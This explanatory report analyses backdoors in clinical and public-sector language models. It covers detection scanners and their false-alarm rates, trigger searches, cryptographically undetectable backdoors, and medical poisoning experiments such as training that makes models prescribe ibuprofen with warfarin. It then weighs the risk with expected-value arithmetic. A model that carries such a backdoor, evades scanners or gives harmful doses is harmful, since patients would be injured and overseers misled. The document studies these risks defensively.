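In the illustrative case, one of 1,000 models has a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were at its upper bound, the scanner would flag about 206 clean models and probably the backdoored one too, so a flagged model would have only about a 0.4% chance of containing a backdoor. If the detection rate were also 20%, the scanner would flag clean and backdoored models about equally often, and neither a flag nor a clean result would be informative. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, Microsoft would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false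 alarm.

Those models would also need to vary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which proposes a different detector, found that the detector's published false-alarm rate came from models trained with a single recipe. On six clean models trained differently, the detector wrongly flagged two. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but results from 13 clean models from one laboratory may likewise not hold for models trained differently.

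The 0.4% figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because Microsoft's scanner also outputs the candidate trigger, which staff can test on new prompts. If a meaningless string makes the model recommend a dangerous dose, the hospital has a good reason to stop using the model, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour.

### What ToxScreen adds

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) published a much broader collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some drop their refusals, some label dangerous requests as safe, and others turn negative in tone. The team assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison.

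The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But a real defender can't add the trigger to the pool, and wouldn't know where in the prompt to put it. Trying every token individually is feasible, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs, and Microsoft's test trigger was five tokens long. Three methods that searched for triggers using the model's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to make a behaviour more likely, never found the real one.

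Instead of planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safety rules without any backdoor. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that turned off refusals, the typical random candidate string defeated the refusal 53% of the time. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random candidates changed the safety label. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat a successful string as evidence that somebody can elicit the behaviour, not as proof of a planted trigger. They could filter out most of the jailbreaks by measuring how each string changed the link between the model's weights and its behaviour.

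A string that looks wrong can still set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes searches that mostly turned up gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, yet on 712 harmful questions the gibberish worked almost as well as the triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its method, applied to a public sleeper agent, ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but although these were close to the real trigger, none of them set off the backdoor.

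The hardest backdoor in ToxScreen for a hospital to rule out is triggered by a topic rather than a special string. The team trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, and the strongest version worked between 55% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A medical equivalent might use the name of a drug or a rare diagnosis as its trigger. Testers could find it if they happened to examine that drug or diagnosis closely, but a search for odd strings would miss it.

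Hughes and colleagues also tried to make backdoors stealthier by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on clean inputs. This worked for some backdoors that changed the model's tone. But backdoors against refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time under the penalty, compared with 39% without it, and every attempt on the 8-billion-parameter model badly damaged its general abilities. The team didn't report whether the surviving backdoors escaped detection. Still, an attacker may not be able to get both a reliable payload and a model that looks untouched, so there is some reason not to assume a detection rate of zero.

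### Backdoors that nobody could detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings even a better scanner could not find every backdoor, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for a customer such as a bank. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any loan application slightly so that the model approves it.

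One way to backdoor any classifier uses digital signatures. The backdoor changes the model's output only when the input carries a valid signature, which nobody without the key can feasibly forge. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs therefore has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can survive even if the customer retrains the model a little.

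A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Under those conditions, no efficient detector could tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. In Bayes' theorem, d and f would be almost equal, so a clean scan would barely change the probability.

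The result rules out a detector guaranteed to work on every kind of model, because such a detector would have to break the cryptography. It doesn't prove that a backdoor in a large language model that writes discharge summaries would be undetectable, since neither construction is that kind of model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender might remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without seeing any germs. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. Because the program receives mostly random numbers, an error planted at x + y is unlikely to do harm.

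This works because addition has a known structure. The proofs for AI models likewise require the true answers to lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or another simple mathematical rule. The paper describes its results as preliminary and offers no equivalent method for free text, where nobody knows a rule for writing one patient's summary as a combination of random ones.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, the rule that recognises the trigger must be learnable, because the model learned it from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. The proof doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or with the randomness of training. It also concerns recovering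 a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set the backdoor off, which a hospital would usually get only after an attack.

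## How much harm could a backdoor do in a hospital or a public agency?

The worked case assumes, for illustration, that a triggered backdoor kills 50 patients in one hospital group before anyone discovers it. The published research offers no real event to check that figure against. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to describe eight hypothetical attacks on health-care AI. An estimate of severity therefore has to rest on arithmetic, laboratory results and disruptions with other causes.

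### From a trigger to a death

Suppose the trigger is the name of one common drug in any record dated after a chosen day, and the payload is a wrong dose. The number of deaths is then a product of five factors:

```
deaths = patients treated before discovery
         × share whose records contain the trigger
         × share of those for whom the model suggests a harmful dose
         × share of harmful doses that reach the patient
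         × share of those patients who die
```

The table applies this to the hospital group's 500,000 patients a year, with invented numbers throughout.

| Illustrative values only | Found after a year | Found after a month | Errors easier to spot | No clinician sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated before discovery | 500,000 | 42,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Records with the trigger | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
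| Harmful dose suggested | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 |
| Harmful dose reaches the patient | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 | always |
| Affected patient dies | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| **Deaths** | **50** | **about 4** | **5** | **200** |

In this example, the same backdoor kills from 4 to 200 people, depending on how the hospital uses the model and how soon somebody notices. A hospital has much more control over those two things than over whether the model has a backdoor.

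The last column shows the effect of the model's access. Goh and colleagues warn that the possible consequences grow as a model gains access to more databases and permission to change records. They recommend least privilege, which means giving the model only the access its task requires. A sign-off rule reduces harm only if clinicians check what they sign, and a busy doctor may not look up a dose that seems plausible.

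Severity also depends on how many people each output affects. A discharge summary concerns one patient, but a model that ranks patients for intensive-care beds or donor organs affects everyone in the queue. One of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios is a poisoned model for allocating transplants. They estimate that it could take three to five years for the bias to show up in the statistics, partly because the United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year. A doctor who spots a wrong dose the next morning can often correct it before it does lasting harm, but the transplants performed before the bias was found could not be reversed.

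Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery would take from six months to more than a year in most of their scenarios. These are expert judgements, and the team rates its confidence in the transplant scenario as low. But there is a real precedent for a long delay, and it involved no attacker. A standard formula for kidney function, used for decades until 2022, included an adjustment for race that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation.

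Random variation in deaths helps explain such delays. Suppose the hospital group has 5,000 deaths in an ordinary year, another invented figure. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is about 70 (the square root of 5,000), so 50 extra deaths would not stand out. Across 100 such groups, the standard deviation would be about 700, and 5,000 extra deaths probably would stand out, but only if somebody pooled the data. Abtahi and colleagues say that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for anomalies because they fear breaking privacy rules. The extra deaths would be easier to spot among patients taking the one drug, if anyone thought to check that group separately.

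### What the medical experiments measured

Several teams have tampered with medical language models on purpose. They measured what the models wrote, and none of them measured harm to patients.

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a test of misinformation in pre-training data in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where some of them work, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. Common medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned. The attack had no secret trigger, so it made the models somewhat worse for anyone who asked about the poisoned topics.

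The team also built a defence that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged content in a hospital, where nearly all the output is harmless. The check is especially useful against backdoors because it examines the answer, so nobody needs to know the trigger. It would probably miss a payload with the right drug for the disease but the wrong dose for that patient.

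Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited the weights directly. By changing about 1.1% of them, the team could replace a chosen medical fact with a false one, which they tested on 1,025 false statements. The models became much more likely to give the false version, even when the team reworded the question, while a general measure of language ability did not change. The team edited one model to say that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, and it repeated the claim in several contexts. Another test used false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited Llama-3 8B model gave a different answer from the unedited model 36% of the time, though the changed answers were not necessarily wrong. An edited fact works much like a backdoor whose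 trigger is a topic, since the model seems normal until somebody asks about that topic.

The experiment closest to the worked case comes from *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 real discharge notes from a public database and tested them on another 200, all shortened with GPT-4. They poisoned the training examples with advice against Covid-19 vaccination, recommendations for unnecessary scans, or prescriptions of ibuprofen together with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. GPT-4o recommended this combination for 0.5% of test patients after clean fine-tuning and 60.2% after poisoned fine-tuning. For the open-weight Llama-3.3 70B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 94.5%.

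Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks. Most of their results support this, but the GPT-4o model with the drug payload scored 61.2% on a set of questions about medical research, while its clean counterpart scored 67.7%. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Even so, a hospital with only the poisoned model would have no reason to worry about its score, because another clean model scored 61.6%.

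A model that prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin to most patients would surely alarm a pharmacist within days. To stay hidden for a year, a backdoor's payload has to appear rarely or look like ordinary clinical variation, either of which limits how many people it harms each day. So an attacker can't simply combine the highest success rate seen in the laboratory with the longest delay before discovery.

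In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) made a similar attempt with BioGPT, a small medical model they had fine-tuned on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients. In one example, the attack replaced Tylenol, a painkiller, with mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy. Automated text-quality scores did not distinguish the answers of the fine-tuned poisoned models from clean ones. But those scores measure things like fluency, and an oncologist would probably find mesna a strange choice for pain.

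These experiments provide evidence on only one line of the illustrative table, the share of triggered records that get a harmful suggestion. The table's figure of 8 in 10 is within the range of their results. None of the experiments tested how many of the suggestions a working clinician would have signed, or what would have happened to the patients.

An attacker may be able to do the same damage without a backdoor. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. The chatbots then gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the instructions. In a smaller test, three leading models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts. *Embracing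 Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article on clinical AI, describes such attacks as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or take actions. But an attacker has to get hidden instructions into each conversation, whereas a backdoor comes with the model to every hospital that installs it.

### What happened when Synnovis failed

The Synnovis attack gives some idea of what happens to patients when an attacker disables a system that hospitals rely on. Synnovis runs blood tests and other pathology services in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked it with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the second week, the two most affected hospital trusts postponed 111 cancer treatments, and 46 organs went to other trusts, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since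 Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) put the total postponed by 22 September at 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures.

In June 2025, a year after the attack, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. One publicly confirmed death among nearly 12,000 postponements is far below the worked case's illustrative 50. The true number is probably higher, because a late cancer treatment might shorten someone's life without anyone tracing the death to a computer failure.

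The main difference between a backdoor and the London cyberattack is how quickly staff would notice the problem. The London hospitals knew almost at once that their blood tests were disrupted, so they could postpone operations and send organs elsewhere. Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack* reports that Synnovis had rebuilt its core systems by mid-August. In the sixteenth week, the two trusts had to postpone only six appointments and five procedures. With a backdoor, nobody would start a workaround, because the model would appear to be working. Once the backdoor was discovered, staff would have to check months of summaries and prescriptions for errors, some of which other doctors would already have copied into later records.

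Ransomware is worse in other respects. It disrupts care for everyone who needs the service, while a backdoor affects only patients whose records contain the trigger. Once staff know about a backdoor, they can also prevent further harm by switching the model off, provided they can still write discharge summaries themselves.

### When many hospitals fail together

The 46 organs could go to other trusts because those trusts did not have the same problem. In a common-mode failure, such as one caused by a backdoor in a model that many hospitals use, the backup may fail along with the system it is supposed to replace.

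The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 showed how far the failure of one supplier can spread. The company handles claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment, and 94% reported financial damage. The association was lobbying for government help at the time, but the disruption was plainly national. The US health department later said the data breach had affected about 192.7 million people. Most of them lost privacy rather than their health, so the figure is a measure of the supplier's reach.

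Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned medical model from a commercial supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions. The estimate is again a judgement, based partly on the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached thousands of a software company's customers by tampering with its updates.

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily raise the average harm, but it replaces many possible local disasters with one possible national disaster. With the worked case's illustrative numbers, the average is 0.5 deaths a year whether the 100 hospital groups share one model or each has its own with independent odds of disaster. But the standard deviation of annual deaths is about 50 with the shared model and 5 with separate ones.

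It also weakens any plan to have one model check another. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this problem, in which β is the share of a system's failure probability that comes from a cause it has in common with its backup. If each model has a probability p of carrying a backdoor, then:

```
P(both have a backdoor) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²
```

If, for illustration, two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, and there is no shared cause, the chance that both contain one is one in a million. If a tenth of each model's probability comes from a shared cause, such as the same poisoned web pages, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing models from different suppliers, along with older versions of the same model, and having clinicians investigate when the disagreements follow a pattern. They acknowledge that nobody has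 tested this proposal in practice or worked out how many false alarms it would cause.

### Automated error in a public agency

Public agencies use computers to decide who gets money, and a mistake in one rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case. It shows how long a harmful automated process can continue even when its victims complain, although it involved neither an attack nor a language model.

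From 2015, the Australian government used a system that compared the income benefit claimants had reported with their annual tax records. The system often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depend on what people earn in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for the other six. The system would assign them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and the government would demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to.

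The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. In 2021, the Federal Court put the total claimed from about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.76 billion. The government refunded money that people had paid, but some of the harm could not be reversed. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

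Robodebt had no hidden trigger. The delay of more than four years happened because each person saw only their own letter, many could not find payslips from years earlier, and officials kept defending the scheme after people inside and outside government had questioned it. A backdoor that wrongly rejected claims from one district or one ethnic group could persist for the same reasons. It would be harder to find in one way, because an auditor could read Robodebt's averaging rule and see the flaw, but nobody can read a payload in a model's weights. However, officials would have less reason to defend a backdoor than a policy their own government had chosen.

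### Ordinary errors and benefits

Clinical language models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with them. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated the possible recommendations for harm. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The best models still did better on safety than generalist doctors. Like the poisoning studies, this one measured recommendations, not injuries.

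The evidence for the benefits is stronger because it comes from real clinics, while none of the backdoor experiments involved real patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that used a language model to check their decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool. The study did not find a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result.

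In the worked case, the model averts a net two deaths a year in the hospital group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it averts five and causes three through ordinary errors. A backdoor with an illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing 50 deaths adds an average of 0.005 deaths a year, so ordinary errors kill 600 times as many people. Even at the high estimate of 1 in 500 a year, the backdoor adds an average of 0.1 deaths, a thirtieth of the toll from ordinary errors. A hospital that wanted to save the most lives in a typical year would work on reducing ordinary errors.

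The worst year is much deadlier with a backdoor than with ordinary errors. If ordinary errors are independent and kill three patients a year on average, they will kill ten or more in only about one year in 900, and 50 deaths in one year is practically impossible. In the illustrative case, a triggered backdoor kills 50 patients at once, or 5,000 if all 100 groups share the model.

However, ordinary errors are not always independent. A model that misses a particular drug interaction will miss it in every hospital, and a faulty update can introduce the same mistake everywhere overnight. The kidney formula did widespread harm for decades without any attacker. An accidental fault could therefore also cause severe harm within a year, but it would hit the most vulnerable patients and be hard for clinicians to notice only by chance, whereas an attacker can design a backdoor to do both.

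## What does an expected-value calculation recommend?

An expected-value calculation using the worked case's illustrative numbers favours running the model by a wide margin, because the backdoor adds an average of 0.005 deaths a year while the model's benefits prevent two. It gives a less clear answer on how much to spend on controls, because that depends heavily on a probability nobody knows well.

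### The rule and the case for it

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, where v is the value of each outcome and p is its probability:

```
EV(option) = p_1 × v_1 + p_2 × v_2 + ... + p_N × v_N
```

The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that it does best on average over many decisions. In an invented example, a health service faces 1,000 unrelated choices, each of which would certainly save one life but has a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten people. If it accepts them all, it saves 1,000 people and kills about 100. Bad luck might add several dozen deaths, but would almost never cancel the gain. If it refused them all, about 900 more people would die. The same argument applies to the hospital group even if it faces this backdoor only once, as long as it makes many other decisions and none is so large that one disaster outweighs the rest.

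The expected-value rule also counts rare events, which an estimate of the most likely value can leave out. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, defines a central estimate as the most likely value. The most likely number of deaths from a backdoor in any year is zero, but the expected number is 0.005, which can be weighed against a cost.

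It also makes different kinds of risk comparable. When the UK transport department appraised railway investments, it used the same figure for road and rail deaths, £1.14 million per death prevented, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 cc1242-3W* (2002). Without a common figure, a government could unknowingly spend far more to save a train passenger than a driver. However, the industry body Railway Safety used £3.46 million for accidents that kill several people and for risks close to intolerable, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 c1243W* (2002).

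### Annualised loss expectancy

Security teams use a version of the rule called annualised loss expectancy, or ALE:

```
ALE = loss from one incident × expected incidents per year
```

If a hospital loses five laptops a year to theft at £2,000 each (invented figures), its annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is £10,000, so locks costing £15,000 a year would cost more than they save. A loss of £100 million expected once in 10,000 years has the same ALE, but the hospital would have to guess at that estimate, whereas it can base the first on a count of stolen laptops.

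An expected-value calculation scores an attack on a language model as the probability of exploitation times the impact, and researchers can measure part of that probability. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) includes a risk function among its formal measures and reports how often various attacks work. One automated attack on models that grade other models' answers succeeded 73.8% of the time against the weakest model, and using a committee of seven different models cut that rate to 19.3%. These rates apply only when somebody attacks, so to calculate an expected loss, an analyst must also estimate how often attackers try and how much damage a successful attack does.

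### The break-even probability

In the worked case's illustrative numbers, the model averts two deaths a year and the backdoor causes 0.005 expected deaths, so using the model saves 1.995 lives a year on average. At national scale, both figures are a hundred times larger, at 200 and 0.5, and the calculation still favors using the model. An expected-value calculation gives 5,000 people dying together no more weight than 5,000 people dying separately.

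How wrong would the event probability have to be to reverse the verdict? The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the severity:

```
p* = deaths averted per year / deaths if the event happens
   = 2 / 50 = 4% a year
```

That 4% is 400 times the illustrative estimate. The national figure is the same, since 200/5,000 is 4%. If a backdoor has a 1 in 10 chance of being triggered each year, the chance that the model carries one would have to reach 40%.

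HM Treasury calls this a switching value and requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option. It also concedes that estimating the probabilities behind an expected value is "often challenging and subjective". Checking whether a probability is below a break-even point requires a less precise estimate. The hospital group can't tell whether the event probability is 1 in 400,000 or 1 in 500, the two ends of the illustrative range, but both are far below the break-even point of 4%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 800 can still agree to run the model.

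The benefit is uncertain too. The Penda Health trial did not find a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes, and HM Treasury warns that benefits usually turn out lower than planners expect. The table shows the break-even probability for two sizes of benefit and three severities.

| Illustrative values only | Model averts 2 deaths a year | Model averts 0.2 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
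| Errors easy to spot, 5 deaths | 40% | 4% |
| Worked case, 50 deaths | 4% | 0.4% |
| No clinician sign-off, 200 deaths | 1% | 0.1% |

Only the bottom-right figure, 0.1%, falls within the range of event probabilities, which goes up to 0.2%. A hospital could be surer of its decision by measuring the benefit and keeping a clinician in the loop, both of which are easier than estimating how many attackers there are.

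If an attacker were sure to use any backdoor within the year, the upper end of the range would be 2%. The worked case would still pass, but every version in the table with a break-even point of 1% or less would fail.

### What removing the risk is worth

Most hospitals can pay for controls on a model instead of running it as it is or going without it. To compare a control's cost with the deaths it prevents, an analyst needs a monetary value for preventing a death.

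British officials use the Value of a Prevented Fatality (VPF). Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) explains that this is the value people place on small reductions in risk across a population, not the value of an identified person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £17 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would pay £1.7 million in total to prevent one death on average. HM Treasury says the figure isn't meant for emergencies or rescues, so it doesn't limit what to spend on saving patients once doctors know which ones have received a dangerous dose.

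HM Treasury refers analysts to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), a regularly updated spreadsheet, for the standard VPF. Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs* lists the costs the department counts for a road death, including grief and suffering, lost output and medical costs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes a separate official value for a fatal injury at work. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts this value at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial.

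With HSE's value, the most that removing the whole risk can be worth each year is:

```
event probability × deaths × £2,264,000
One group:    1/10,000 × 50    × £2,264,000 = £11,320
100 groups:   1/10,000 × 5,000 × £2,264,000 = £1,132,000
```

Only the value of a death comes from HSE. The other numbers are illustrative figures from the worked case, and the answer changes a great deal across the range of event probabilities.

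| Illustrative event probability per year | Most worth paying, one group | Most worth paying, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400,000 | £283 | £28,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £11,320 | £1.13 million |
| 1 in 500 | £226,400 | £22.6 million |

The value placed on preventing a death is disputed. *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* (2019) reports that Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, argued that the official VPF, then about £1.8 million, was invalid and far too low. The London Economic gives his alternative as £8.59 million, which would raise the hospital group's £11,320 to about £43,000. Uncertainty about the probability of the event affects the result far more than this dispute does.

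The calculation also leaves out injuries to patients who survive. In the previous section's illustrative breakdown, 1,000 patients receive a harmful dose and 950 of them live. HSE's average cost for a workplace injury that causes at least seven days' absence is £45,600. If each survivor's injury cost that much, the group's limit would rise to about £15,700 a year. Including the cost of checking and correcting old records would raise it further.

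Removing a backdoor set to trigger years from now is worth almost as much as removing one set to trigger today. HM Treasury discounts future effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, so a death ten years from now counts as about 86% of a death today.

Hospitals may not count all these costs when they budget for security, because ALE calculations often cover only the organisation's own losses. HSE estimates that an employer bears £111,200 of the cost of a workplace death, about 5% of the total. If a hospital bore a similar share of the cost of a patient's death, its expected loss in the worked case would be £556 a year.

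Controls that also catch ordinary mistakes are much easier to justify. Suppose closer monitoring would expose a backdoor after a month instead of a year, cutting the illustrative death toll from 50 to 4. The protection against the backdoor alone would be worth about £10,400 a year to one group. If the monitoring also prevented a tenth of the three deaths a year that the model's ordinary errors are assumed to cause, it would be worth another £679,000 a year.

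### One audit for everyone

Now suppose that an independent audit of each year's version of the model costs £100,000 and would catch a fifth of real backdoors (both numbers are invented). Assume also that the audit raises no false alarms and that an equally good clean model is available if it finds a backdoor. The audit is then worth £2,264 a year to one hospital group, so no single group should buy it. It is worth £226,400 a year across 100 groups, more than twice its cost.

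The audit is worth the money because all 100 groups run the same weights. Sharing weights makes a common-mode failure possible, but it also means one audit covers every group. If each group used its own model, the country would need 100 audits costing £10 million in total, and none would be worth the money.

Each group still has a reason to let somebody else pay. Buying the audit would take the full £2,264 from at least 45 of them, and the rest would benefit without paying. So the natural buyer is a national health service, a regulator or the model's developer. Guidance for individual organisations may not account for this. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, tells companies to weigh a precaution against the risk from each activity, not to add up its cost across all similar equipment. It leaves government and regulators to consider how the public reacts to accidents with many deaths. A hospital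 that followed similar advice could reasonably reject the audit, and nobody would buy it unless a national body did its own calculation.

Whether to buy the audit depends on the probability estimate, unlike whether to run the model. The audit breaks even at an event probability of about 1 in 23,000 a year, which is well inside the illustrative range. It would be worth paying up to about £4.5 million for the audit at the highest estimate, but the audit isn't worth its price at the lowest.

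### When to wait for a better test

A test has value in this kind of calculation only if some result would change what the hospital does. If no replacement model is available, the hospital group should stop using the model only when the chance of a backdoor exceeds 40%. An alarm can raise that chance from the illustrative 1 in 1,000 to above 40% only if it is more than about 670 times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one. A scanner that caught 88% of backdoors would therefore need a false-alarm rate below about 0.13%. Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to rule out a rate of 21%.

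By this calculation, a hospital with no alternative should keep using a model that has failed such a scan, at least until staff have tested the suspected trigger. If a good replacement is ready, an alarm only has to justify the expense and disruption of switching, so the scan is more useful to a hospital that has a spare model.

The group usually shouldn't wait for a better scanner before using the model, because it can start now, run the new scanner when it arrives and switch the model off if necessary. Waiting avoids only the risk from using the model before then. On the illustrative numbers, a year's delay would lose two lives to prevent 0.005 expected deaths.

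Delay makes more sense when a decision is hard to undo. For such projects, HM Treasury recommends real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open. A hospital might be unable to stop using a model easily because it has signed a long contract or lost the staff who know how to write summaries. Suppose it would be stuck with the model for ten years, but a perfect test will arrive next year. In the worked case, the test would prevent at most 0.05 expected deaths over the decade, too few to justify losing two lives by waiting. But with the high estimate of 1 in 500 and no clinician sign-off, the test could prevent up to four expected deaths, while a year's delay would lose a net 1.6 lives, so waiting would be the better choice.

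### Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?

An expected-value calculation adds up deaths regardless of who dies. The model's benefits might reach all 500,000 patients, while a backdoor harms only those whose records contain the trigger, which in the previous section's illustration are the 5,000 patients who take one particular drug. If benefits are spread evenly, the model averts 0.02 deaths a year among them and the backdoor causes 0.005, so they still gain on average. But their break-even probability is only 1 in 2,500 a year, compared with 1 in 25 for patients as a whole. At the high estimate of 1 in 500, the model would therefore increase deaths in this group even though it reduces deaths overall.

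HM Treasury asks analysts to report effects on different groups and allows them to give extra weight to people on low incomes. Under its formula, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group with half the median income as for one at the median. The formula applies to money, but a similar weight on deaths would not change the overall result in the worked case. A death from a backdoor would have to count 400 times as much as any other to reverse it. Counting years of life instead of deaths would not reverse it either. If each victim lost 60 years and each person saved gained only six, the model would still save 40 times as many years as were lost.

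Some critics think no weight would fix the problem. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total effect on wellbeing, ignores the distinction between persons. One patient's recovery doesn't compensate another who dies, and neither agreed to the exchange. Most patients won't know that a language model drafted their discharge summary.

Utilitarians reply that the two people who would die each year without the model haven't consented to that either. They are harder to picture because nobody can name them, but their deaths are just as real. The economist John Harsanyi added another argument by asking what people would choose if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. In the worked case, the model cuts an average patient's yearly risk of death by 1 in 250,000, and the backdoor adds 1 in 100 million. A patient who knew nothing else would surely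 accept the model.

This is a good reply when the victims could be anyone, but it is weaker when people have reason to think an attacker would single them out. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs. That was probably an accident, but a deliberate attacker could choose a trigger that picks out the same people. A patient from a persecuted minority can't be expected to judge their own risk by the average patient's. Hospitals could tell patients about the model and let them ask for a summary written by a person. If 1% of the hospital group's patients did so, about 0.02 more lives would be lost each year on the illustrative numbers. The group would also have to pay staff to write the summaries, but those staff could take over if the model had to be switched off.

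## When does expected value become an unreliable guide?

Expected value becomes an unreliable guide when its inputs are wrong in ways the analyst can't see, or when one extreme outcome determines the answer. In the worked case, the illustrative event probability would have to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4% a year before the hospital group should stop using the model. That is a wide margin, but the analysis behind the estimate could be mistaken, attackers could respond to the hospital's defences, and the harm could be far worse than 50 deaths. People have also long disagreed about whether very small probabilities should count at all.

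### When the analysis itself may be wrong

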